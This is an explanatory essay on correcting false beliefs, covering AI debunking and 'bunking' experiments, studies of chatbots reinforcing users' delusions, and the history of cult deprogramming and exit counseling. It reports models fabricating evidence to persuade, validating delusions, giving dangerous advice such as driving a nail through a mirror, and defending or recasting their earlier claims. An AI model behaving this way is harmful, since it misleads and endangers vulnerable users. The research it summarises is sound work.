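Rapport seems to have contributed little to the AI's persuasiveness. The researchers had another AI model rate the AI's first message in each conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, grouped into five types. When the AI argued without facts, it built about as much rapport as in the standard version but was far less persuasive. When it was told only to inform people, it built much less rapport (1.4 standard deviations less), yet belief fell as much as usual.

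The same pattern appeared across individual conversations. When the AI's messages scored one standard deviation higher on evidence and rebuttal, belief fell by 4.9 points more. The difference was 3.2 points for citing sources and experts, and almost exactly zero for rapport. These are correlations, and the AI may have found more evidence against theories that were easier to refute. The experimental comparison is stronger evidence, but its low-rapport messages were businesslike rather than hostile, so it does not show that Tom can be rude to Marta and still persuade her with facts.

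People probably didn't change their minds simply because they were overwhelmed by the standard AI, which wrote more than 1,200 words per conversation. The shorter version used roughly half as many words and cut the factual claims from about 26 to 18, and belief still fell by 13.8 points. Dropping the weaker arguments would probably weaken the effect only slightly, although the experiment didn't test how few would be enough.

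In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested 955 people and found that the AI's arguments worked about as well when participants thought they came from a human expert, so people were not simply deferring to a machine. Costello and colleagues also combined data from three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their minds more. But even at a fairly low level of trust, the conversation lowered belief by 10.7 points more than an unrelated chat did. Low trust reduced the benefit but did not cause the argument to strengthen belief in the theory, which can happen in principle when someone thinks that critics attack only true ideas.

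Costello and colleagues conclude that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. That would be hard for most relatives, because a believer may have spent years on a theory, and someone who has spent an evening reading about it will soon meet a claim they can't answer. The conclusion is also still a prediction, because the "human expert" in Boissin's experiment was actually an AI.

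### One message instead of a conversation

In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, the researchers gave each of 903 believers the standard conversation, a single message or, as a control, a chat on an unrelated subject. They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, which wrote the single message to answer each person's own reasons. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and 11.8 after the message. After adjusting for starting belief and the control group, the researchers estimated that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, though the 95 percent credible interval was wide, from 58 to 101 percent.

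This suggests that Tom doesn't have to persuade Marta in person. He could ask for her reasons, take time to check the facts, and send her a letter that answers each reason. She could read it without having to reply. A letter that argues against earthquake prediction in general would differ from the treatment in the experiment.

Fewer people also dropped out when they got a single message. About 5 percent of those in the standard conversation left the study before rating their belief again, compared with 0.8 percent of those who got one message and 2.4 percent of the control group. Some people doubtless left because a conversation takes longer. But leaving is as close as these experiments come to Marta not picking up the phone, and survey participants stand to lose a payment by leaving. The dropouts do not explain the fall in belief. When the researchers assumed that everyone who left had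 not changed their mind, the conversation still lowered belief by 12.5 points relative to the control group.

### People with more to defend

Brooks and Marta cared far more about their theories than most people care about the moon landings. In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, 320 people who had talked with an AI that could use evidence described their theory as very or extremely important to how they saw the world. Their belief fell by 8.0 points on average. In the second experiment, belief fell by 9.8 points relative to the control group among people who placed this much importance on their theory and by 14.7 points among the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

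The 2024 study had found a significant difference in the same direction. Among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, the conversation lowered belief by 5.8 points (confidence interval 0.3 to 11.4). Importance therefore probably weakens an argument's effect, perhaps by a third or more, but there is no sign of an average backfire in any of these groups. The people at the top of this scale may still be less committed than Brooks, who wrote to a security agency about his theory.

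The second experiment also gives some indirect evidence on entrenchment. If arguing makes a belief harder to revise, people who have already had many arguments about it should be harder to persuade. Before the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed that they had heard many arguments against their theory and had discussed it with people who disagreed. People with more of this experience changed their minds about as much as people with less. However, the experiment didn't randomly assign this experience, and people already persuaded by an earlier argument would no longer have counted as believers.

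The quality of the earlier arguments may matter more than their number. Participants changed their beliefs less if they considered the counterarguments they had already heard weak or unconvincing. The effect was 3.5 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in agreement with that description. Perhaps people who hear poor arguments conclude that the other side has no better ones. If so, Tom's first attempt could make his second harder, even if it did not raise Marta's confidence.

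There are good reasons to be cautious about this link. A stubborn person is likely to call any argument weak, so the rating may reflect stubbornness rather than the effect of bad arguments. The researchers tested many such traits after the fact, and under one of their two statistical methods, the data were about equally likely whether or not the link was real. The result is also hard to reconcile with the drug-testing experiment, in which students were surer after beating arguments they thought were strong. Settling the matter would take an experiment that gives people a weak argument first and a strong one later.

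Support from friends did not seem to make people's belief in a theory harder to reduce. The researchers asked participants how many of the people close to them agreed with the theory. Even among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. Someone who formed a belief with a chatbot may have no friends who share it, but does have a chatbot that agrees every day, and the researchers did not ask about that kind of support.

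### Theories tied to prejudice and politics

Antisemitic conspiracy theories should be hard to correct, because they are old and often bound up with religious or political identity. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group talked to it about working from home. Others read a short statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterargument.

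The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control conversation and 9.3 points more than telling people, without giving any reason, that they held a dangerous belief. That statement therefore lowered belief by about 4 points more than the control conversation. It was the bluntest correction in these experiments, and on average it had little effect but did not backfire. The debunking conversation worked less well for people who believed most strongly in the whole set of theories and for those who viewed Jews most unfavorably.

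About a month later, 896 of the participants answered again. Among those who had discussed their theory with the AI, average belief had first dropped from 82.3 to 67.4 and then risen to 70.3, so four-fifths of the drop remained. But belief in the control group had also drifted down by then, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the immediate effect survived. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 study, where there was no detectable fading after two months.

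The study also shows that people can have personal reasons for believing a well-known theory. Depending on the theory, between 31 and 60 percent of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. A ready-made rebuttal would have missed many of them. Many of these believers were therefore like Brooks in having private reasons, although his theory was private too.

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed false claims that fraud decided the 2020 US presidential election. The AI tailored its case either to the person's information or to their values. Both approaches reduced confidence more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the theory was wrong, and neither worked significantly better than the other. The AI fact-checked people's claims in both, so the result doesn't show that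 an appeal to values can replace evidence. The 2024 study had found a fall of 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the same election.

Belief fell most among the strongest election deniers in Hopkins's experiments. That is the opposite of what we would expect if arguing entrenched the belief, but it is easy to read too much into it, because people at the top of a scale have more room to fall and extreme ratings tend to be closer to average when measured again. In the antisemitism study, the most committed people changed their beliefs less. *Just the Facts* found no clear difference by starting belief.

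### When nobody has written the rebuttal

An AI arguing about the moon landings can draw on decades of collected evidence, but it has much less to work with when an event has just happened. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All the participants, 472 in the Trump experiment and 1,042 in the Kirk experiment, suspected a conspiracy.

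Some participants discussed their suspicions with an AI, some read a list of the known facts, and some discussed an unrelated subject. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with the unrelated discussion. These effects are a little over half as large as those for older theories. The studies differ in more than how much evidence was available, but we would expect smaller effects if evidence is the main reason these conversations change minds.

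The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list of facts in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, so the list can have lowered it by only about a point. This is an important qualification to *Just the Facts*, because people seem to need facts that address their own reasons for the belief. The back-and-forth of conversation could also explain the gap, but a single tailored message had most of the effect of a conversation in the other study, which suggests that the tailoring explains it.

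Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI used less factual rebuttal than in its conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often stressed how much was still unknown, asked open questions and pointed people to reliable sources. The AI lowered belief in a conspiracy but didn't increase trust in the official account, perhaps because there hardly was one.

It is unclear whether a debunking conversation protects people against later conspiracy theories. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with a second attempt. People who had discussed the first attempt with the debunking AI had about half the odds of believing that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked participants about a later attack on a church in Michigan. They found no significant effect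 on suspicions about that attack, although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower.

A belief formed with a chatbot resembles breaking news in this respect. An AI asked about chronoarithmics could have drawn only on general knowledge of mathematics and encryption. So the smaller effects after the two attacks are probably a better guide to such beliefs than the 20 percent effect in the 2024 study, at least at first. But Tom can produce new evidence about Marta's formula in an afternoon by comparing its predictions with the public record of earthquakes, whereas nobody could do much to speed up the investigation of the Trump shooting.

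## Using a chatbot to correct a belief that a chatbot produced

People in the debunking experiments already held their theories before they talked to the AI, whereas Marta's chatbot helped write hers. Costello and colleagues tested a much shorter version of her situation. They used an AI to make people surer of a conspiracy theory, which they call "bunking", and then used a second AI conversation to try to undo the effect.

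### Four bunking experiments

Each of the 3,996 participants, all American adults, named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, which they had rated between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI then argued either for or against the theory, chosen at random. In three of the four experiments, its instructions allowed it to invent evidence. The median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes, and participants wrote about 120 words each.

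Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. When the chatbot argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 13.6 points, about as much as it fell when the chatbot argued against the theory (12.1 points). People whose chatbot had argued for the theory then read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, and had to confirm that they understood. Next, they talked to a new copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions, and it rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation.

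Study 2 used ordinary GPT-4o, which misled participants just as readily. Belief rose by 11.9 points, and the correction then lowered it by 15.4, to 3.2 points below where it started. One participant went from 49 to 99 percent sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behavior, then dropped to 10 percent after the correction.

In Study 3, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, which cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points. In Study 4, which used four newer models, belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Correction reversed the effect of bunking in this study too, although the corrector was always GPT-4o, an older model than any of the persuaders.

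People whom the AI had misled and then corrected ended up believing their theory less than they had at the start, but belief fell further among people who had only heard the case against it. In Study 1, the corrected group finished 5.8 points below their starting point, compared with 12.1 for those who had only heard the case against. In Study 2, the figures were 3.2 and 12.9. Some of the bunking's effect may have survived the correction, or the correction may have been weaker than ordinary debunking because it concentrated on the first AI's false claims. Everyone in the bunking group got both the notice and the conversation, so the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

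People also preferred the AI that misled them, though they gave their ratings before the correction revealed that it had. On a scale from −2 (adversarial) to 2 (collaborative), participants in Study 1 gave the bunking AI 0.83 and the debunking AI 0.41. They thought the bunking AI had stronger arguments and more new information, and they did not consider it more biased. Study 2 had similar results. One sentence in the paper, about data pooled from all four studies, gives the debunking AI the higher ratings, which conflicts with the abstract and with these results. A chatbot that objects therefore starts at a disadvantage to one that agrees. The disadvantage is small, since people rated even the debunking AI as more collaborative than adversarial.

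### A belief minutes old and a belief months old

The experiments show that a belief can still be corrected after an AI has argued for it. We can infer much less from them about Marta's formula, because her situation differs from the experiments in almost every way that might matter.

| Feature | Bunking experiments | A long spiral |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the belief | Minutes | Three weeks for Brooks, several months for many others |
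| Confidence beforehand | Unsure | Often close to certain by the time anyone objects |
| Who made the case | Mostly the AI, usually for a theory already in circulation | The person and the chatbot together, for a theory of their own |
| What the person had staked | Nothing, in an anonymous survey | Work, reputation and relationships |
| When correction came | At once | Weeks or months later, if at all |
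| Disclosure | A written notice that the AI might have misled them | None, and the chatbot may still vouch for the belief |
| What the corrector could see | The whole transcript and the instructions to mislead | Whatever the person chooses to show |
| Afterward | The misleading conversation was over | The old chat is still there to reopen |

Almost all of these differences should make correction easier in the experiments. The notice may have helped a lot, because it let people blame their mistake on the AI's deception instead of feeling foolish. Nobody instructed Marta's chatbot to deceive her, and the idea about the moon was hers. She also has months of her own explanations to fall back on.

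The bunking AIs were instructed to persuade people and allowed to lie. Of the factual claims they made for the theory, 41 percent of Claude's were false, as were 82 percent of Grok's and 89 percent of Gemini's. Marta used an ordinary chatbot, which has no such instructions, so more of what it told her may be true, which is to her advantage.

### How earlier messages shape the next reply

If Marta asks a chatbot whether her formula works, the answer can depend on whether she asks in the earlier conversation or a new one. The earlier conversation reaches the model through its context window, the text it can draw on for a reply. The original ChatGPT had room for only about 3,000 words, but some current models can take in hundreds of thousands. The model's replies pick up the vocabulary, tone and assumptions of that text. This is usually helpful because people don't have to explain their project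 again in every message, but the model can pick up false assumptions in the same way.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, isolated the effect by giving five models the same conversation history. A researcher posed as Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, and talked with GPT-5 Instant for 116 turns, in which they developed a shared theory that reality is a computer simulation. The team then sent each model worrying messages from Lee, for example about stopping his psychiatric medication, with no history, after the first 50 turns, or after all 116. They presented the earlier replies to each model as its own. Human raters scored the new replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety.

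When given the full conversation history instead of none, GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 to 2.12 and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08. Gemini denied sending thoughts into Lee's mind when it had no history, but said that it did when it had the full history. The same history made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant safer. After 50 turns, Claude's safety score rose from 1.96 to 2.79 and GPT-5.2's from 1.71 to 2.71, because their replies used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell.

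*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real conversations. The researchers took excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had the models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 produced delusional content at a rate of 15.6 percent, compared with 86.2 percent for the original chatbots, but that gap exaggerates the progress because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they added earlier messages from the same conversation, GPT-5.4's rate rose by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages. With 350 extra messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30 to 41 percent.

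The two results may be compatible. Fifty turns of Lee's messages contain many signs of illness that a single message lacks, so some history can help a model that responds well to such signs. Hundreds more messages may add few new signs but much more text that treats the belief as true. Claude's safety score also fell from 2.79 at 50 turns to 2.47 at 116. However, the studies used different models and conversations, and a researcher played Lee, so this explanation is only a guess.

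*Lost in Delusion* reports that in simulated conversations, the longer models had gone along with a delusional user's premises, the less likely they were to direct the user to help. Going along with the user's premises had no such effect in matched conversations about distress without delusion. This suggests that in Marta's chat history, the messages that take the formula for granted may be more harmful than those that sympathize with her.

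### Asking the same chatbot in the same conversation

Marta already trusts her own chatbot, so its doubts would carry weight with her. The difficulty is getting it to object at all.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day. The messages were written as if from a man who was stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and who gradually developed psychotic ideas involving AI. Four models never described his state in clinical terms, and six did so only from day 21 onward. The two GPT-5.1 models recognized a problem earlier, on days 7 and 14, but never suggested that he take a break from them. Three Claude 4.5 models recognized a problem and suggested a break within the first week. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have gone differently.

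A chatbot may also object to an action while accepting the belief behind it. Gemini told Lee not to recruit followers but continued to treat the simulation as real. When he described suicide as a way out of the simulation, it argued that destroying his body would cut him off from the system. Nicholls and colleagues point out that this argument fails as soon as Lee decides that Gemini has misunderstood the simulation's rules.

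Asking a model to assess the conversation sometimes helps. At the end of the full history, the researchers told each model it was being tested and asked it to do this. Gemini described its own failures accurately, but GPT-4o defended what it had said. A sincere question isn't always enough, since ChatGPT kept reassuring Brooks when he asked it for a reality check.

When a chatbot stops supporting a belief, it has to explain why it agreed before. Claude's replies to Lee typically stopped the exchange, admitted fault and urged him to contact other people. In one reply, Claude wrote, "I got caught up in the beauty of the framework we were building". GPT-5.2 sometimes apologized too, but it also recast earlier claims as metaphors, which Nicholls and colleagues think a user might experience as gaslighting. They consider openly admitting fault the most credible way for a chatbot to reverse its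 position, though they did not test either approach on real users.

Developers could make chatbots more likely to object to delusions. In the simulated conversations of *AI Psychosis* (2026), users' delusional language grew over time, but this growth slowed or reversed when the AI received a score for how delusional the latest message sounded. *Lost in Delusion* had four weaker models judge whether the user held a delusion and then write themselves advice on how to reply. The models confirmed fewer delusions, but their judgments were unreliable. One missed 80 percent of the delusional messages, and another flagged as delusional 62 percent of the messages that expressed only distress.

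### Starting a fresh conversation

A new chat doesn't include the months of text written as if the formula works. The New York Times account excerpted by Longreads gives this as the reason Gemini could correct Brooks's belief.

But a fresh chat also lacks the warning signs in the earlier conversation. With no history, GPT-5.2 treated some of Lee's claims as metaphors and offered to help turn his mission into a creative manifesto. It also suggested perceptual tests of whether the world is simulated, which someone in his state could easily have read as confirmation. After 50 turns, it refused to design such tests. Grok 4.1 Fast gave dangerous answers even without any history. For example, when Lee said his reflection was a hostile being, it told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backward.

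A fresh conversation seems to suit questions about the claim better than questions about the person. A chatbot doesn't need to know anything about Marta to explain that tides are a poor basis for predicting earthquakes to the day, but it can't infer from one polite question that she has stopped sleeping.

A new chat may not be entirely fresh, because some chatbots, including Marta's, carry memories from one conversation to the next. If she opens a new window without turning memory off, the chatbot may already have the formula's history when she asks her first question. DelusionEval and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* tested chatbots without such memory, so they don't show how much difference it makes.

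### Asking a different model

Switching models can help more than starting over, if the second model is unlikely to confirm the belief. In *Lost in Delusion*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed a delusion in fewer than 5 percent of their replies to delusional users. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, did so in 41 percent, and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61 percent. The other studies also found large differences between models.

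| Study | Mostly resisted the delusion | Often went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholls and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| *Lost in Delusion* | GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B and three smaller open models |
| *DelusionEval* | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20 |
| Sterna and colleagues | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4 |

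None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. *SimAI* (2026), published that November, reproduced similar failures with 42 simulated users, but it tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For newer models, the evidence comes from the developers. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 rates it about level with Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing. The company's report on Claude Mythos 5.1 describes mixed results compared with Mythos 5 but similar behavior in long exchanges. Both summaries cover wellbeing as a whole rather than delusions specifically.

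A newer model isn't necessarily a better critic. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4 Turbo produced delusional content at a rate of 32 percent, GPT-4o at about 50 percent and GPT-5.4 at 16 percent. A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared tests of the same version of GPT-5, accessed through OpenAI's interface for programmers, in August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful as protective behavior, and in October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o also behaved much worse through that interface than in the ordinary ChatGPT window, so published scores may not describe the chatbot that Marta would use.

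The second model's task may matter as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o did badly when Nicholls and colleagues gave it a delusional conversation as its own. But it was also the corrector in all four bunking experiments, where it received the conversation as a document with instructions to find the false claims. This suggests that, instead of continuing her conversation with a second chatbot, Marta would do better to give it the transcript as someone else's work and ask it to check for errors. The bunking transcripts were short and mostly about well-known theories, though, so two months of tidal calculations would be harder for a chatbot to review.

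### When a chatbot that used to agree begins to object

Researchers know far more about how chatbots reply to delusional users than about how those users react when a chatbot objects. Nicholls and colleagues warn that a sudden reversal could feel like abandonment, and that the user might keep the belief after losing the chatbot that helped build it. They also expect some users to move to more permissive models, but their study had no human participants, so it could not measure how many do.

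Some evidence comes from ordinary users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that it was cold and rigid, and later updates restored some of the warmth. These people missed the old model for all kinds of reasons, so their complaints don't show how someone in a spiral would react.

Marta could stay with the same chatbot and rephrase her question until she got an answer she liked. This can be easy, as a test of Grok showed. When Lee declared his love with no conversation history, Grok replied that it had no emotions and did not feel the same way. The researchers then reworded the message to call the model Anima and mention discoveries it had made with Lee, and it answered, "I choose you back".

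Repeating a question word for word seems to change the answer less than rewording it does. The researchers generated five more replies to one message each for Claude and Grok. Claude took the same position every time, and Grok gave similarly dangerous answers in four of the five. But if each new wording has a 20 percent chance of getting a favorable answer, ten attempts have an 89 percent chance of producing at least one. If Marta remembers only that answer, she will think she has found support, even though the other nine replies may have disagreed with her.

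### How a question can carry the old answer with it

Suppose Marta opens a different chatbot with no memory of her and writes, "My tidal formula has passed its first tests. How should I present it to seismologists?" The helpful reply is advice on presenting, so the second chatbot seems to agree with the first, although she never asked it whether the formula works. Brooks's first attempt to check his theory with Gemini went wrong in much the same way.

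Pasting in material from the old chat can have the same effect. The first chatbot's summary will probably leave out the two missed earthquakes and describe the excellent fit in technical language. *Lost in Delusion* provides some related evidence. In one version of the experiment, the four weaker models summarized the conversation before each reply, which cut the odds that they would direct the user to help by 39 percent. These models were summarizing their own conversations, so a summary that a user carries to a different chatbot might do more or less harm.

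A more neutral question would be, "Someone has fitted a formula based on tides to past earthquakes. It missed the last two. How likely is it to predict the next one to the day?" Suppose Marta is 90 percent sure of her formula, and a chatbot asked the first question responds warmly to 95 percent of true theories and 85 percent of false ones. By Bayes' rule, a warm response should raise her confidence only to 91 percent. Now suppose the chatbot responds warmly to the second question for 80 percent of true theories and 5 percent of false ones. A cold response should then lower her confidence to 65 percent, and a warm one should raise it to 99 percent. These percentages are invented, but they show why a check is useful only to the extent that true and false theories tend to get different responses.

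The same arithmetic applies if Tom asks a chatbot how to explain to his mother that her earthquake formula is nonsense. It will probably help him whether or not the formula works, so Marta would be right to give its answer little weight. They could instead word the question together, include the formula's misses as well as its hits, and put the question to two or three models before either of them sees a reply. Even if all the models agree, that is not the same as several independent experts agreeing, because the models learned from much of the same text and none of them has checked the earthquake records unless someone supplied them.

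## Exit counseling: how people are helped to leave cults

In the 1970s, many families in North America and Europe faced a problem much like Tom's. Their grown children had joined groups such as the Hare Krishnas, the Children of God or the Unification Church, whose members (nicknamed Moonies) believed that its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, was the Messiah. Sociologists mostly call these groups new religious movements rather than cults. When arguing at home failed, some parents paid specialists to intervene. The first specialists used force, but their successors developed exit counseling, a set of voluntary, planned conversations that help a member reconsider the group.

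### From abduction to conversation

Deprogramming began in 1971 with Ted Patrick, an aide to California governor Ronald Reagan. After the Children of God tried to convert his son and nephew, Patrick decided that such groups "programmed" people and that only force could undo it. *Exit Counseling and the Decline of Deprogramming* (Kent and Szimhart, 2002) describes how deprogrammers seized members, held them for days and argued with them, sometimes ridiculing their leaders. Kent is a sociologist, and Szimhart worked on more than 300 cases as a deprogrammer and exit counselor.

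Between 1975 and 1977, American judges commonly gave worried parents temporary guardianship of their adult children. A California appeals court threw out several of these orders in 1977, and judges elsewhere became more cautious. Without such an order, holding an adult against their will was usually a crime, and Patrick eventually went to prison.

The most damaging case involved Jason Scott, a young Pentecostal whose mother hired a deprogrammer named Rick Ross in 1991. Ross's team held Scott for almost a week, but he did not give up his church, and he sued. Shupe (2005) reports in *Deprogramming* that a jury awarded him more than $4.4 million. A volunteer for the Cult Awareness Network had referred Scott's mother to Ross, so about $1 million of the award was punitive damages against the network, which went bankrupt.

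Critics also objected on principle, arguing that adults have a right to unusual religious beliefs and that deprogrammers used the same pressure they accused cults of using. Defenders replied that brainwashing had already taken away members' free choice, so deprogramming could not violate it.

Failed deprogrammings gave families a practical reason to stop using the method. Many groups had told their members to expect persecution, so an abduction made the group look right. Barker (2011), a sociologist who studied the Unification Church, writes in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* that kidnapped members frequently went back "more fanatical than before". That would fit the case in which Marta treats an attack on her formula as evidence for it. But Barker gives no measurements of belief before and after, and the people who resisted deprogramming were probably already among the most committed.

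Steven Hassan, who became one of the best-known exit counselors, went through a deprogramming himself, which he describes in Religioscope's interview *From deprogramming to strategic interaction* (2003). In 1976, after 27 months as a Moonie, he fell asleep at the wheel of a van and broke his leg. While he was recovering at his sister's house, his father took away his crutches, and former members began to criticize Moon. Hassan refused to engage. The next day, in his father's car, he considered breaking his father's neck.

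Then his father wept and asked what Hassan would do if it were his own son. They agreed that Hassan would listen to the former members, and that if he still wanted to go back afterward, his father would drive him there. On the last day they showed him a speech in which Moon told members of Congress that no American was foolish enough for him to brainwash. Hassan had heard Moon call Americans stupid at least a hundred times. "He's a snake," he thought, and his belief collapsed.

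Hassan says that his parents' direct confrontation "just made me deeper inside". Yet the former members kept criticizing Moon for days after the deal, and a piece of evidence eventually changed his mind. The deal gave him a reason to consider it. This is one man's memory of events 26 years earlier, and he has since made his living from an alternative to deprogramming. He took part in about a dozen deprogrammings before he gave them up in 1977. He thinks ten succeeded, but he found them traumatic for everyone involved.

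### An exit counseling case, step by step

Exit counselors begin with the family. In *Deprogramming*, a talk from the International Cultic Studies Association, the exit counselor Carol Giambalvo describes two or three days of formal preparation. The relatives learn what the group teaches and practice talking about it without starting a fight. The counselors watch how the relatives behave under pressure and decide who should be in the room. They turn some families away, such as parents whose real complaint is that their son plans to marry someone of another race. Kent and Szimhart add that counselors ask how the member has changed since joining, and go ahead only if there is evidence of harm.

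Next, someone has to get the member to talk. Sometimes a relative simply asks. Sometimes the counselors arrive just after the family has announced the meeting, or one of them stages a chance encounter with the member at a party and steers the conversation to the group. The member can leave at any time, which is the main difference from deprogramming. But a member who doesn't know that the friendly stranger is a paid counselor hasn't really consented to counseling. If Tom tried something similar and Marta found out, she would have good reason to trust him less.

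When a member agrees to listen, the counselor still has to earn their respect. In *Five Elements of Cult Counseling*, Wood, a former Moonie, advises counselors to master the group's doctrine and vocabulary, because members dismiss critics who have not studied their beliefs. Marta dismissed Tom for this reason when she told him he had not read her work. Wood also recommends saying at the start that the meeting is not a battle and will have no winner.

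Hassan then talks about other groups before he mentions the member's own. As a Moonie, he had readily agreed that the Hare Krishnas were a cult, and members of most groups can likewise recognize other cults. He asks the member how these other groups recruit people and keep them from leaving. One method is to make members terrified of life outside the group. Moon once took his New York followers to see *The Exorcist* and told them that this was what happened to people who left. Hassan explains how irrational fears differ from reasonable ones and how other groups create irrational fears. He then asks whether the member could imagine leaving their own group and being happy.

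By this point the member has agreed to a general standard and now has to apply it to their own group. Counselors bring internal documents, court records and the leader's speeches. They also help the member reconstruct the first weeks in the group, including what the recruiters concealed and what produced the feeling of a spiritual breakthrough. Wood instead starts with the group's doctrine and leaves comparisons with other groups until late. No one seems to have tested which order works better.

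Former members often join the conversation. They know the group from the inside, so a current member can't easily accuse them of ignorance. A contented former member also shows that people can leave without disaster. Before arranging a meeting with a former member, Hassan asks current members whether they would be willing and under what conditions.

Finally, the counselors leave the decision to the member. Giambalvo says the purpose is an informed choice, even if everyone in the room hopes the person will leave. Those who leave may need a lot of help. *Recovery from Abusive Groups* points out that a deprogrammed person loses every relationship in the group at once, rather than gradually, as someone who drifts away does. Some people who leave after exit counseling spend one to three weeks at a residential center.

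One of the few firsthand accounts of the whole process comes from an Australian couple. In 1993 Rick Larsen hired Szimhart and a colleague to counsel his wife, Helen, who had taken the name Xanthe, left her family and moved more than 2,000 miles to follow a group called Extra-Terrestrial Earth Mission. The intervention succeeded, and the Larsens wrote a book about it, which they would have been less likely to do if it had failed.

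Hassan later concluded that one big meeting was often impractical, partly because groups had begun warning members never to spend three days with their families. His Strategic Interactive Approach, described in Freedom of Mind's *Cult Deprogramming vs. Strategic Interactive Approach*, relies instead on many small contacts. Relatives use ordinary calls, letters and visits to rebuild trust, learn how the member sees things, and occasionally ask a question that might raise a doubt. Freedom of Mind is Hassan's own organization, so its comparison favors his method.

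### How the argument changes

Exit counselors use argument, though they often deny trying to convince anyone. In ICSA Today (2014), one practitioner says that counselors only bring out doubts the member has been suppressing, such as doubts raised by having secretly bought meat for a supposedly vegetarian guru. But the same article describes counselors challenging members' rationalizations, and Wood checks a group's quotations from scripture against the originals.

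Deprogrammers used much the same arguments as exit counselors. Dubrow-Eichel studied the five-day deprogramming of a Hare Krishna member and, according to Kent and Szimhart, was surprised by how rarely anyone confronted the man personally. Apart from a brief use of force at the start, the deprogramming was largely conversation and teaching. So if deprogramming hardened some people's beliefs, the abduction is at least as likely a cause as the arguments.

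Exit counseling shifts the main subject of the argument from whether the doctrine is true to how the member came to believe it. Telling a member that "Moon is not the Messiah" invites them to defend the doctrine, which they have practiced doing. They may never have considered how they were persuaded, or whether the same methods would have made them believe something else.

A simple calculation shows how powerful the second kind of argument can be. Suppose Marta was 5 percent confident in her idea about the moon before she discussed it with the chatbot, and its enthusiasm alone raised her confidence to 90 percent. Tom shows her two earthquakes that the formula missed, and she agrees that two such misses are ten times as likely if the formula is false. By Bayes' rule, her confidence should fall to 47 percent. If she instead realizes that the chatbot would have been just as enthusiastic about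 a worthless formula, its enthusiasm is not evidence for hers, and her confidence should return to 5 percent.

In practice, her confidence in the belief would probably not fall that far, because some of what the chatbot told her about tides is true and she would still have her own explanations, like the participants in the firefighter experiment. The best experimental support for this kind of argument is the suicide-note study, in which a lesson on how false impressions persist mostly corrected the participants' false beliefs, though those beliefs were less than an hour old.

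Explaining where a belief came from also does not show that it is false, because people sometimes reach true conclusions for bad reasons. Even if Tom shows that a chatbot flattered Marta, he still needs the earthquakes the formula missed as evidence that it fails.

### How often it works

The best-known success rate for forced deprogramming comes from a questionnaire that the psychologist Michael Langone printed in a newspaper for people worried about cults. About 1,500 parents of members received the newspaper, and 94 replied. They described 62 forced deprogrammings, of which 39 (63 percent) succeeded immediately. The other 23 people returned to their groups, though six later left on their own.

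Dubrow-Eichel and two colleagues reported success in 10 of 15 cases, or 67 percent. This figure combines deprogrammings and exit counselings, so it is not a success rate for exit counseling alone. Even if the cases had been a random sample, 15 is so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 85 percent. Deprogrammers themselves estimated success rates of 75 to 85 percent.

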